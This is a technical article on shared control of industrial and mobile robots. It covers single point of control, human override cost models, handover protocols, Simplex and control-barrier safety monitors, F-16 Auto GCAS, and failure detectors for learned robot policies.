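Industrial robot safety has a rule called *single point of control*. While someone controls the robot from one place, typically using a pendant inside its working area, nobody elsewhere may start it moving. Without the rule, a colleague at a desk could press "start" while a technician's hand is next to the gripper.

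The new edition of ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the standard for industrial robots, lists single point of control as a safety function, separately from the emergency, protective and normal stops. Its companion standard for complete installations, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), gained a section on local control, remote control and single point of control, according to *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), an article from the industrial controls maker IDEC. ISO 10218-2 also sets binding performance requirements for safety functions. A lease service written as ordinary application software would probably not meet them without further evidence of its reliability.

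The mode switch applies a similar principle. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that each position of the switch must permit only one control or operating mode, and that the switch must be lockable in each position, for instance by removing a key. The technician can then carry the key into the cell.

ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition, links the rule to the requirement on control devices in EU machinery law. Under that requirement, if a machine has several control positions, using one must prevent the use of the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops.

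The exception makes sense because stop commands do not conflict the way motion commands do. If one person orders "left" and another "right", the robot may do something that neither intended, whereas two stop commands lead to the same stop. Giving more people a stop button also makes it more likely that someone reacts. If each of three people has a 10% chance of missing a hazard, and their lapses are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. In practice, lapses are rarely independent, because the same shelf may block everyone's view. Three people also cause roughly three times as many false stops as one person.

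Stopping a robot can cause harm, for example when it is holding a heavy box high. Everyone may therefore have the authority to request a stop, while the robot's controllers determine how to carry it out. Releasing a stop differs from requesting one because it brings the robot closer to moving. On Spot, which supports several software and hardware stops at once, any single active stop prevents the motors from powering on. One party can therefore prevent movement, but whoever holds control can start it only when all stops are clear.

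The ISO standard does not cover hazards caused by the movement of a mobile platform on which a robot is mounted. For the warehouse robot, the standard applies only to the arm, so the designer needs another justification for applying single point of control to the wheels.

### When a person should override

A rule about who may take control does not determine when taking control is worthwhile. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) treat this question as a cost calculation for a human and an autonomous controller with the same goal.

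Suppose the software is in control. Let V_A be the expected cost of the rest of the task if it stays in control, and V_H the expected cost if the human takes over at the next step. The cost advantage of human control is D = V_A − V_H. An attempt to override costs H, which stands for the shift of attention and the risk of the transition, and it succeeds with probability p. The human incurs H either way, so the expected cost of an attempt is

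H + p·V_H + (1 − p)·V_A = V_A + H − p·D

Doing nothing costs V_A. The attempt is at least as good when p·D ≥ H, or

D ≥ H/p

With H = 1, the human should override once the advantage reaches 1.25 if p = 0.8, but only once it reaches 5 if p = 0.2. The human should therefore leave a poorly performing robot alone for longer when the takeover mechanism is unreliable.

For a one-dimensional system, let x be the distance from the target. Each step multiplies x by b under human control and by c under the software, and the future costs are P_H·x² and P_A·x² for the value of x after that step. The advantage of human control is then (c²P_A − b²P_H)·x². The model also makes the switching cost proportional to x², so x² cancels:

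c²P_A − b²P_H ≥ H/p

The designer can compute this condition in advance, and it holds at every distance from the target. Both properties follow from assuming that the switching penalty is zero when the robot is exactly on target and quadruples when the error doubles. This assumption is odd because a supervisor's loss of attention does not follow that pattern.

#### The alternative of an agreed handover

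In the model, the software can also request a handover, which always succeeds but adds a cost A, so switching costs H + A in total. An attempted override is the better way to switch only while D ≤ A/(1 − p). Overriding is therefore the best option when D lies between H/p and A/(1 − p), and no such range exists if p is below H/(H + A). With H = A = 1, that limit is 0.5. At p = 0.2, the human should therefore never override alone, and an agreed handover is worthwhile once D exceeds 2.

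The published rule contains a mistake for low values of p. The proof compares an agreed handover with an override but not with doing nothing, so the rule triggers a handover as soon as D exceeds A/(1 − p). In one of the paper's settings, where H = 0.35, A = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the rule would trigger a handover at D = 0.4, giving up 0.55 to avoid losing 0.4. The correct limit there is H + A. The mistake does not affect the derivation of H/p.

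In the one-dimensional example with these costs, overriding was never optimal for p below 0.636. It became optimal at some steps from about p = 0.68, and at p = 0.9 it was optimal at 32 of the 40 steps. In a second example, a car keeping to its lane, switching control between the software and the human reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with software alone, but by only about 1% compared with constant human control.

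The rules also treat the two parties unequally. When the human is in control, the software can regain it only with the human's agreement, so a human who does nothing keeps control indefinitely. Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier (2012), in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents*, asked whether and when an autonomous agent should take over from a human operator. It should in the case of the unconscious F-16 pilot. A designer who adopts Flip-Team's switching rules therefore needs an exception for a human who has stopped responding.

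#### The quadrotor test

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 s. An automatic controller that made fast, high-effort corrections stood in for the human. The researchers set p by hand to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the middle of the descent and 0.4 near the end, and gave these values to the switching policy.

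| Strategy | Average total cost | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Software throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human whenever the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant software control. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which do not match these results. The paper attributes the threshold rule's poor result to unnecessary switches. But that rule switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so the timing of its switches is a more likely cause than their number.

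The main obstacle to using H/p is determining p, which nobody has yet calibrated on real operators. Banik and Hovakimyan leave this to future work. Their two papers also define p differently. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds. The paper with the quadrotor test defines it as the likelihood that the human overrides at all, and proposes estimating it from how often people intervened when they could have. Only the first definition fits the derivation. If a supervisor intervenes on 2 of 100 occasions and succeeds both times, counting interventions gives p = 0.02 and a threshold of 50H, but the threshold should be close to H because this supervisor's attempts have always worked.

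The formula is still useful for design. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the threshold to a quarter, and a designer can raise p with a more reliable link and a takeover command that the robot always obeys.

### A handover protocol

The Spot lease transfers ownership without checking that the new owner is ready, and Flip-Team treats an agreed handover as a single event. A working protocol has to specify the steps of the handover. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s when its planner detects that the aisle is blocked 9 m ahead and needs a remote supervisor to take over.

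1. The planner offers control to a named person. The offer carries a number and specifies what it covers, here the wheels but not the arm.
2. Information goes with the offer: the reason, the robot's speed and load, the position of the arm, people nearby, the restrictions in force and the age of the data.
3. The supervisor confirms by returning the offer's number. The robot then cancels the planner's lease and issues a new one in a single step, and the supervisor's screen shows "you have control" only after the robot reports the change.
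4. A deadline limits the wait. To stop half a metre short of the obstacle, the robot must start its stop after at most 9 − 0.5 − 1.01 = 7.49 m, so it can wait about 5 s. It refuses any confirmation that arrives later.
5. If the deadline passes, control goes to a default holder chosen in advance. Here that is the fallback controller, which brings the robot to a stop with the load level.

Who should hold control until a handover offer is accepted depends on the reason for the offer. At a shift change, the present supervisor is still able to do the job and should keep control until the next one confirms. But when a robot is stuck in a blocked aisle, its planner has already reported that it can't continue and the supervisor hasn't accepted control, so neither is a suitable default.

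Messages can get lost at any step. If the confirmation is lost, the supervisor must not believe that the transfer happened, so the screen shows the transfer only after the robot reports it. If the report is lost, the supervisor has control without knowing it. The robot should therefore pass control to the fallback controller unless it receives a first command or keep-alive signal within a second or so.

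Five seconds may also be too short for a person who was busy with something else to take over. If so, the robot should stop before offering control. A forced takeover skips the offer, but the person still needs the same information.

### How failures appear in logs

The log should record every change in who holds control, every refused command and every command the motors executed. The entries below are invented and use lease numbers like Spot's and a keep-alive timeout of 3 s.

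| Failure | Entries in the log | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two commanders | 10:02:14.1, planner, lease 5, forward at 1.5 m/s, executed. 10:02:14.2, service tool, no lease, reverse at 0.3 m/s, executed. | The service tool reached the motors by a route without a lease check. |
| No commander | 10:05:30, lease 6 returned. 10:05:32, no owner, wheels at 0.5 m/s. | The last command outlived its sender's ownership. |
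| Expired holder | 10:07:03, last keep-alive for lease 7. 10:07:06, lease 7 stale. 10:07:41, lease 7 fresh, forward command executed. | A supervisor resumed after 38 s, possibly with an old picture of the aisle. |
| Transfer nobody noticed | 10:11:20, lease 8 issued to supervisor, no confirmation. 10:11:52, first input from supervisor. | The supervisor had control for 32 s without using it. |

In a milder case of two commanders, the log has commands accepted under lease 6 and a series of commands refused under lease 5. The check worked, but somebody is probably pressing buttons without realising that they have lost control. When a command is refused, the interface can tell that person who has control now.

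The system needs a rule for what happens when a holder reconnects after its lease has expired. On Spot, a stale lease becomes fresh again if nobody else has acquired it, which suits a brief radio dropout. After a longer gap, the warehouse robot should ask the returning supervisor to confirm the current situation before accepting a motion command.

A program can search the log for most of these failures. Whenever the wheels or arm move, the log should show exactly one valid holder for that part of the robot, and every new lease number should follow either a confirmation or a forced takeover with a named person. These checks require synchronised clocks on the robot and its control stations. An error of half a second could reverse the apparent order of a transfer and a command, making a correct handover look like a conflict or hiding a real conflict.

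## Building a monitor that can take control from the main controller

A handover takes several seconds because the next holder has to look at the situation and confirm. That is too slow when someone steps out in front of the warehouse robot, and the main controller may have failed to notice them. The monitor then has to take control without the main controller's agreement, early enough for the fallback controller to bring the robot to a safe state.

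### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such a takeover is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used it to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A fallback controller computes its own command at every step, and a decision module selects either that command or the main controller's to send to the motors.

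The decision module uses two sets of states. The *safe region* contains states in which the robot can remain indefinitely, such as standing still with the load level. For an aeroplane, which can't stand still, it might be a holding circle. The *recovery region* contains every state from which the fallback controller can reach the safe region without breaking a safety rule. It is the safe set from the first section, calculated with the fallback controller in control.

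At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the main controller's command would lead to. If that state lies in the recovery region, the module sends the command to the motors. Otherwise, it sends the fallback controller's command. Either way, the fallback controller can still succeed from the next state, so a robot that starts in the recovery region never leaves it. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so a developer can replace the neural network that drives the robot without redoing the proof, provided that the robot's body, brakes and fallback controller stay the same.

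There are two ways to check whether a state lies in the recovery region. Engineers can compute the region in advance, which makes the check at run time very fast. But Hobbs and colleagues note that this becomes intractable for machines with many moving parts, and that the computed region is often much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the decision module can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step. This works better when the surroundings change, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

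The architecture also adds components that can fail and more software for an attacker to target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### When the switch has to happen

The warehouse robot needs 1.01 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.68 m in the 1.05 s the robot takes to stop. The decision module therefore has to switch at a gap of at least 2.69 m.

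Suppose the monitor waits until the gap is 2 m. The fallback controller then brakes as designed, but the robot and the person collide about 0.7 s later, with the robot still moving at roughly 0.7 m/s. No later decision can prevent the collision, because the robot had already left the recovery region when the monitor switched controllers.

The required gap depends strongly on speed and on how hard the fallback controller may brake:

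| Speed | Braking | Gap for a person standing still | Gap for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.21 m | 1.09 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.55 m | 1.83 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.01 m | 2.69 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 1.58 m | 4.46 m |

The last row matters when the arm is extended with a heavy box and hard braking could tip the robot. If the decision module still used 2.69 m, the robot would have to either hit the person or drop the load. The module therefore needs the arm's position as well as the wheel speed as inputs.

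The standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, use the same kind of sum. The speed-and-separation formula in ISO/TS 15066, whose content ISO has since moved into ISO 10218-2, sets the protective separation distance at

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, S_r the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and S_s the distance it covers while braking. For the warehouse robot these are 1.68, 0.45 and 0.56 m. C allows for a part of the body that reaches past the point where the sensor detects the person, such as an outstretched arm when a scanner at ankle height detects only the legs. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. With 0.85 m for the arm and 0.15 m for the two position errors, again illustrative values, the distance grows to 3.69 m. The standard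 does not cover the robot's wheels, so the formula serves only as a method for them.

More than 60% of the 2.69 m comes from assuming that the person is moving toward the robot. In a busy aisle, many people within that distance are standing still or walking away, and the robot will slow down for them too. A system that reliably measured each person's speed could use a shorter distance, but an error in that measurement could then cause a collision.

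### Making the decision on time

The 0.3 s reaction time has to include the wait for the monitor's next check. If the monitor goes from ten checks a second to two, the longest wait grows by 0.4 s. The robot and the person together close another 1.24 m in that time, and the required gap rises to 3.93 m.

In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno illustrate their switching rule with a drone that has to stay inside a virtual fence. The monitor intervenes when the drone is within δ_B + δ_P of the fence, where δ_B is how far the drone drifts after a correction and δ_P is how far it can fly between two checks.

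The main controller may also fail to send a command, for example because its software is stuck in a loop. De Niza and colleagues therefore add a small, verified piece of code that runs just before each deadline and issues a simple safe command, in this case to hover. They tested it on a small Parrot drone while six cameras tracked its position. A person flew the drone with a game controller, standing in for an unpredictable main controller. The monitor, rather than the controller, ran late because it used a logic solver whose computing time nobody could bound. When the solver took too long, the hover command kept the drone inside the fence. They don't report how many flights or interventions there were, so the test shows that the mechanism works on real hardware but not how often it fails. A late command needs its own check because it is based on old sensor data and may no longer be safe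 when it arrives.

The monitor also has to keep running when the main controller's computer fails. Nesti and colleagues place the two in separate virtual machines on one chip. The neural network runs under Linux, while the monitor, the fallback controller and the links to sensors and motors run under a real-time operating system. A hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between them, prevents a crash or a break-in on the Linux side from spreading. This protects against software faults, but a failure of the chip or its power supply would affect both sides, so the brakes should engage automatically when power is lost.

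### Black-Box Simplex: checking the fallback plan at run time

The original architecture needs a fallback controller that engineers have proved correct in advance. This is realistic for a robot that can simply brake, but much harder for a dozen robots crossing one another's paths, because braking one may put it in another's way. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the requirement by having the decision module check each fallback plan before relying on it.

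Suppose the warehouse robot holds a checked plan to drive on for one step, then brake and stand still. At the next step:

1. The main controller proposes to keep driving at 1.5 m/s.
2. The fallback controller builds a new plan that starts with this command and then brakes.
3. The decision module simulates the new plan to its end, including the standstill.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
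5. The robot carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

If a person has come too close, the new plan fails the check and the robot carries out the rest of the old one, which is to brake. The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts with a safe plan, and the decision module only replaces it with another safe plan, so the robot always has one to follow. The proof holds even if both controllers are faulty, but it requires the decision module and its model of the world to be correct.

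A second theorem addresses the opposite risk, that the decision module might reject everything. The main controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: its commands always leave a safe plan available, the fallback controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real fallback controllers will not always find a safe plan that exists. A poor one stops the robot in situations where a better one would have let it continue, but it doesn't make the robot unsafe.

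#### The simulated tests

In the first test, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, so they all headed for the centre. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All 12 robots arrived, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units, just above the allowed minimum of 1.7. In a run with seven robots, the fallback controller itself produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the robots got out safely by following the previous plan.

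The second test used simulated F-16 aircraft that also flew towards the centre of a circle and had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. Mehmood and colleagues chose neural networks as the fallback controller. These were derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for pairs of aircraft, so the test went beyond what that system was designed for.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with plan checking |
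|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours than plan checking, which intervened only as much as the limit required.

Flying this close to the limit is a weakness outside simulation. A margin of half a foot is safe only if the aircraft fly exactly as the model predicts, and here the same model both checked the plans and simulated the flights. The researchers also tested a version that allows for sensor errors and disturbances. It took only about 2 ms to compute all the states that seven robots might reach. The aircraft require more computation. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor handling 15 in turn would cover roughly 7 s of flight in the 2 s between decisions. Longer plans would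 need more processors or a simpler model.

For the warehouse robot, people are the hard part to model. A check that assumes people keep their present course can approve a plan that fails when someone turns round. The proof requires the plan to be safe for every movement the model allows, so the check has to assume that a person can move at 1.6 m/s in any direction.

### Control barrier functions: changing a command as little as possible

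Simplex switches from the main controller's command to full intervention in one step. That can throw a load, wear out the brakes and startle people nearby. A control barrier function lets a monitor adjust the command gradually.

The designer first chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the region to be protected and zero at its edge. The robot may approach the edge, but more and more slowly as h shrinks. In general form, for a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under a command u, the condition is

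L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes under the command. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero, so the inequality prevents h from decreasing at the edge. Of the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's command. If the main controller's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

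Take the warehouse robot driving straight towards a shelf. Let D be the gap to the shelf, v the speed and a the commanded acceleration, with braking limited to 2 m/s² and the reaction time left out for simplicity. The braking distance is v²/4, so a suitable function is

h = D − v²/4

The gap shrinks at the rate v, so h changes at the rate −v − va/2. With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

−v − va/2 + γh ≥ 0, or a ≤ 2(γh/v − 1)

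With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the filter gives these limits:

| Gap to the shelf | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.56 m | 3.00 m | 2 m/s² |
| 2.06 m | 1.50 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.31 m | 0.75 m | −1 m/s² |
| 0.56 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter starts to slow the robot at 2.06 m, whereas a Simplex monitor with the same data would do nothing until 0.56 m and then brake fully. A larger γ makes the filter slow the robot later and more harshly, starting at 0.94 m when γ = 4 per second.

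At the edge, the filter requires exactly the braking that the robot can deliver, so a permitted command always exists. If worn brakes deliver only 1 m/s², a permitted command may not exist, and the guarantee fails. Setting h = D doesn't work either, because the rate at which the gap shrinks depends on the present speed and not on acceleration, which leaves the filter nothing to adjust.

Hobbs and colleagues compared two Simplex monitors with two barrier filters on a simulated vehicle that kept accelerating towards a wall. All four let the vehicle use nearly the same range of states, but the barrier filters intervened slightly earlier. Barrier filters also protect the robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders submit code to run on a group of small robots. The operators cannot verify every submission, so the filter prevents collisions without inspecting the code.

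The filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, and Mehmood and colleagues object that it may sometimes find no solution. Hobbs and colleagues accept this and keep a fallback controller behind the filter. The warehouse robot could sensibly combine a barrier filter for routine slowing with a Simplex switch at the edge of the recovery region.

### Synergistic Simplex and faults shared by monitor and controller

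Safety standards traditionally prohibit a monitor from using the output of unverified software. The monitor therefore has less information than the main controller and intervenes too often. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs a monitor could use without weakening its guarantee.

The work builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for driverless cars. Its monitor finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm that is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height within a given distance. Because detection is guaranteed only within that distance, the car is guaranteed to stop in time only up to a certain speed. When the main controller misses an obstacle, the monitor stops the car, even if the obstacle is in the next lane.

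The new design adds a link in each direction between the monitor and the main controller. The first link sends the main controller the constraint its command would violate, so that it can propose another. If the new command also fails the check, the fallback controller brakes. This link is easy to justify because the monitor checks every command before the car executes it. The second link sends the monitor the main controller's estimate of the lane boundaries. The monitor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

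#### Which outputs a monitor may use

The second link can let a fault in the main controller reach the monitor. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph whose arrows show which functions depend on which others. The monitor covers one function, here obstacle detection, and must not use any output on which that function depends. If the main controller's image preprocessing erases a pedestrian and the monitor uses the same processed image, both miss the pedestrian. With separate inputs, the monitor would have detected the pedestrian.

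Lane detection passes the test because it and obstacle detection don't use each other's output. The guarantee therefore still holds if only obstacle detection fails, but not if lane detection fails too. In that case, the new link makes a crash more likely than it would be with Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane detection fault alone has a 20% chance of causing a crash, an unprotected obstacle detection fault has a 50% chance, and a lane detection fault has a 50% chance of misleading the monitor. If both functions fail, the crash risk in the researchers' model is 20% with Perception Simplex, 40% with the new design and 60% with no monitor.

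The independence test only looks for a path from one function to the other, so two functions can pass it while depending on the same camera. Glare could then disable both at once, a case the guarantee does not cover. The proof is valid under its assumptions that sensors never fail and that lane detection is correct, but a designer would have to show that such joint failures are rare.

The warehouse robot has the same problem if its monitor ignores people in neighbouring aisles. If the robot's estimate of its own position is off by one metre, it could treat a person straight ahead as being on the other side of a shelf. If the main controller and the monitor share that estimate, neither will brake. The monitor could instead measure distance directly with its own scanner and use the map only to choose between gentle and full braking. A wrong map could then make the braking less comfortable,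 but the monitor would still protect the person.

#### The simulated tests

The researchers tested the second link in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded the main controller's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, which imitates a complete failure to detect the obstacle. They ran each of three systems ten times in each of two scenarios, for a total of 60 runs.

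| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle beside the lane. Completed routes took about 15 s with either monitor and 10.5 s without one. The rise from one to seven completed routes is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one type of scene, with stationary obstacles and no traffic. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who walks into the road.

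CARLA's driving model could not accept external constraints, so the team tested the first link separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes by changing lanes before it reached the braking zone. Nobody has tested the two links together.

### Returning control to the main controller

The system needs a rule for when the fallback controller returns control to the main controller. In an unlatched design, this happens as soon as the condition that triggered the switch clears. A latched design waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular posture or a person's approval.

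An unlatched monitor can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches the 2.69 m boundary in front of someone who is standing still. The fallback controller brakes, and after 0.1 s the robot has slowed to 1.3 m/s. The required gap at that speed is only 2.33 m and the actual gap is 2.55 m, so the main controller takes over again and accelerates. The cycle repeats, and the robot moves towards the person in jerks. Nesti and colleagues warn that two controllers can be stable separately and still produce unstable motion when they alternate.

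The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. The monitor might take control when the gap falls to 2.69 m but return it only after the gap has exceeded 3.2 m for two seconds. Another remedy is to blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary. A barrier filter largely avoids the problem because it doesn't switch between controllers.

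The release condition should also depend on why the monitor intervened. If a person walked through the aisle and left, automatic return is reasonable, because nothing was wrong with the robot. If the main controller tried to drive into someone it should have detected, the same error is likely to recur, and someone should investigate before the robot resumes. The monitor often can't distinguish these cases, but it can count interventions, so a designer might let the robot resume by itself twice in ten minutes and require a supervisor's approval after the third intervention.

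Black-Box Simplex returns control to the main controller as soon as that controller's proposal passes the check again. This worked in the test with 12 robots, where every robot reached its target despite ten rejections. But none of the robots had a fault that a person needed to look at, so the test gives little evidence about when automatic return is wise.

Whatever the release condition, the main controller should replan from the current state, and the new plan should go through admission like any other.

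### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious pilot over Arizona, is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the main controller. It has been in regular service in the F-16 fleet since the autumn of 2014.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre started now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It always performs this one manoeuvre, although a search among several might sometimes find a better one. Engineers could verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognised it from their training. The system returns control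 as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The requirements for the aircraft's collision-avoidance system are, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed or when a part it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull the aircraft into the ground. Switching off is an acceptable response to a fault because a capable pilot is normally still flying, but a warehouse robot with no one at the controls should stop when its monitor fails.

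The pilot keeps final authority and can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it manually, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off. The system can therefore protect a pilot who is unconscious or distracted, but a pilot who is confident and wrong can still override it. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch was important for winning pilots' trust.

#### Nuisance activations

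Trust depended even more on avoiding unnecessary manoeuvres. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection. The engineers needed a measurable definition of "unnecessary", so in a 1995 study they had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They expressed the timing as the seconds left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Based on the results, they classed an activation with less than 1.5 s left as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

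The warehouse robot's designers could use the same method, but they would need their own measurement of how close experienced workers let a robot come before they step aside or reach for the stop button. If the calculated gap of 2.69 m is much larger than that distance, the monitor will often intervene when nobody feels at risk, and staff will look for ways to disable it. Lowering the threshold would let the robot leave the recovery region, so the remedy is to reduce its speed. At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs a gap of only 1.09 m.

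Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a robot among people, because the ground doesn't move and is mapped. The 2016 rescue shows that a monitor can take control correctly in real service when neither the person in charge nor the supervisor can act. One rescue isn't enough to calculate a success rate, which would also require the number of flights in danger, missed activations and false activations. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 98% reliability that impressed test pilots, but they don't define what it measures.

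## Monitoring learned robot policies and setting the alarm threshold

Auto GCAS compares a predicted path with a physical limit, but many failures of learned policies cross no such limit. A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements, usually after training on human demonstrations. Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper closes beside a box and the arm moves to the packing table empty. Its speed, force and distance from people are all normal, so a Simplex monitor would not intervene. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows similar failures in simulated household tasks. In one, the robot failed to grasp a can of soup and stopped moving. In another, it got stuck after putting down a mug, then drifted away without closing the microwave.

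A monitor for such failures computes a score s(t) from what the robot has seen and done so far, and raises an alarm when the score first reaches a threshold. Three numbers describe how well it works:

- The *false alarm rate* is the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm.
- The *detection rate* is the share of failed runs in which it raises an alarm.
- The *detection time* is the time from the start of a failed run to the first alarm.

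A designer also needs to know the warning time, the time between the alarm and the harm. Studies rarely report it, because measuring it requires someone to mark when each run went wrong. Detection time is a poor substitute because an alarm in a failed run counts as a detection even if nothing had gone wrong yet. A monitor that raises many early alarms at random can therefore look both sensitive and fast.

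The rates apply to whole runs, not single checks. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 600 checks in a minute. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 45% of successful one-minute runs would trigger at least one false alarm.

### Inconsistent plans and lack of progress

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024 that combines two signals. The first is inconsistency between consecutive plans. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may hit the obstacle.

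Two plans can also differ harmlessly, because the policy randomly samples each one from a range of good options. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one. It adds up these distances over the run, so both persistent small jitter and a single large jump raise the score.

A robot can stall while still producing consistent plans. To detect stalls, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to assess whether the robot is on course, based on the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 s on average to respond, which is fast enough for detecting a stall but too slow when a box is slipping.

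In a simulated task in which two mobile robots closed a box, plan consistency detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. Its overall accuracy was 96%, compared with 95% for one baseline that measured how well the policy could reconstruct its own actions. When failures mostly involved lack of progress, plan consistency alone detected only 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93% but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

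The physical test used a mobile robot that pushed a chair into place, with ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation among the policy's plans (baseline) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Plan consistency | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 s |
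| Sentinel (both signals) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

### Internal features of the policy

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate progress from the policy's own internal activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. They fit a linear function that predicts from these how much of the task remains, using successful demonstrations only. The monitor's score is this estimate minus the share that should remain at that moment:

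s(t) = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here μ is the average length of a successful run. If a lift normally takes 20 s and the probe estimates after 15 s that 60% remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The calculation takes 0.026 ms because the policy has already computed the activations. However, the score depends on elapsed time, so a warehouse robot that waits ten seconds for someone to pass would look like one that has stalled. The designer would have to stop the clock during permitted pauses.

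The team tested the probe on π0.5, a policy that takes images and language instructions, in 600 simulated runs across six tasks. Half of the runs failed. The table shows the share of failures detected at a false alarm rate of 5%. SAFE is an earlier detector that also reads internal activations but needs failed runs for training. Robometer is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates task progress.

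| Monitor | Halfway through the run | Three quarters through | By the end | Mean detection time, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.60 |
| SAFE, version with memory | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.53 |
| SAFE, version without memory | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.75 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 62% | 72% | 0.56 |

The probe is therefore cheap and needs no failures for training, but it missed about a third of them.

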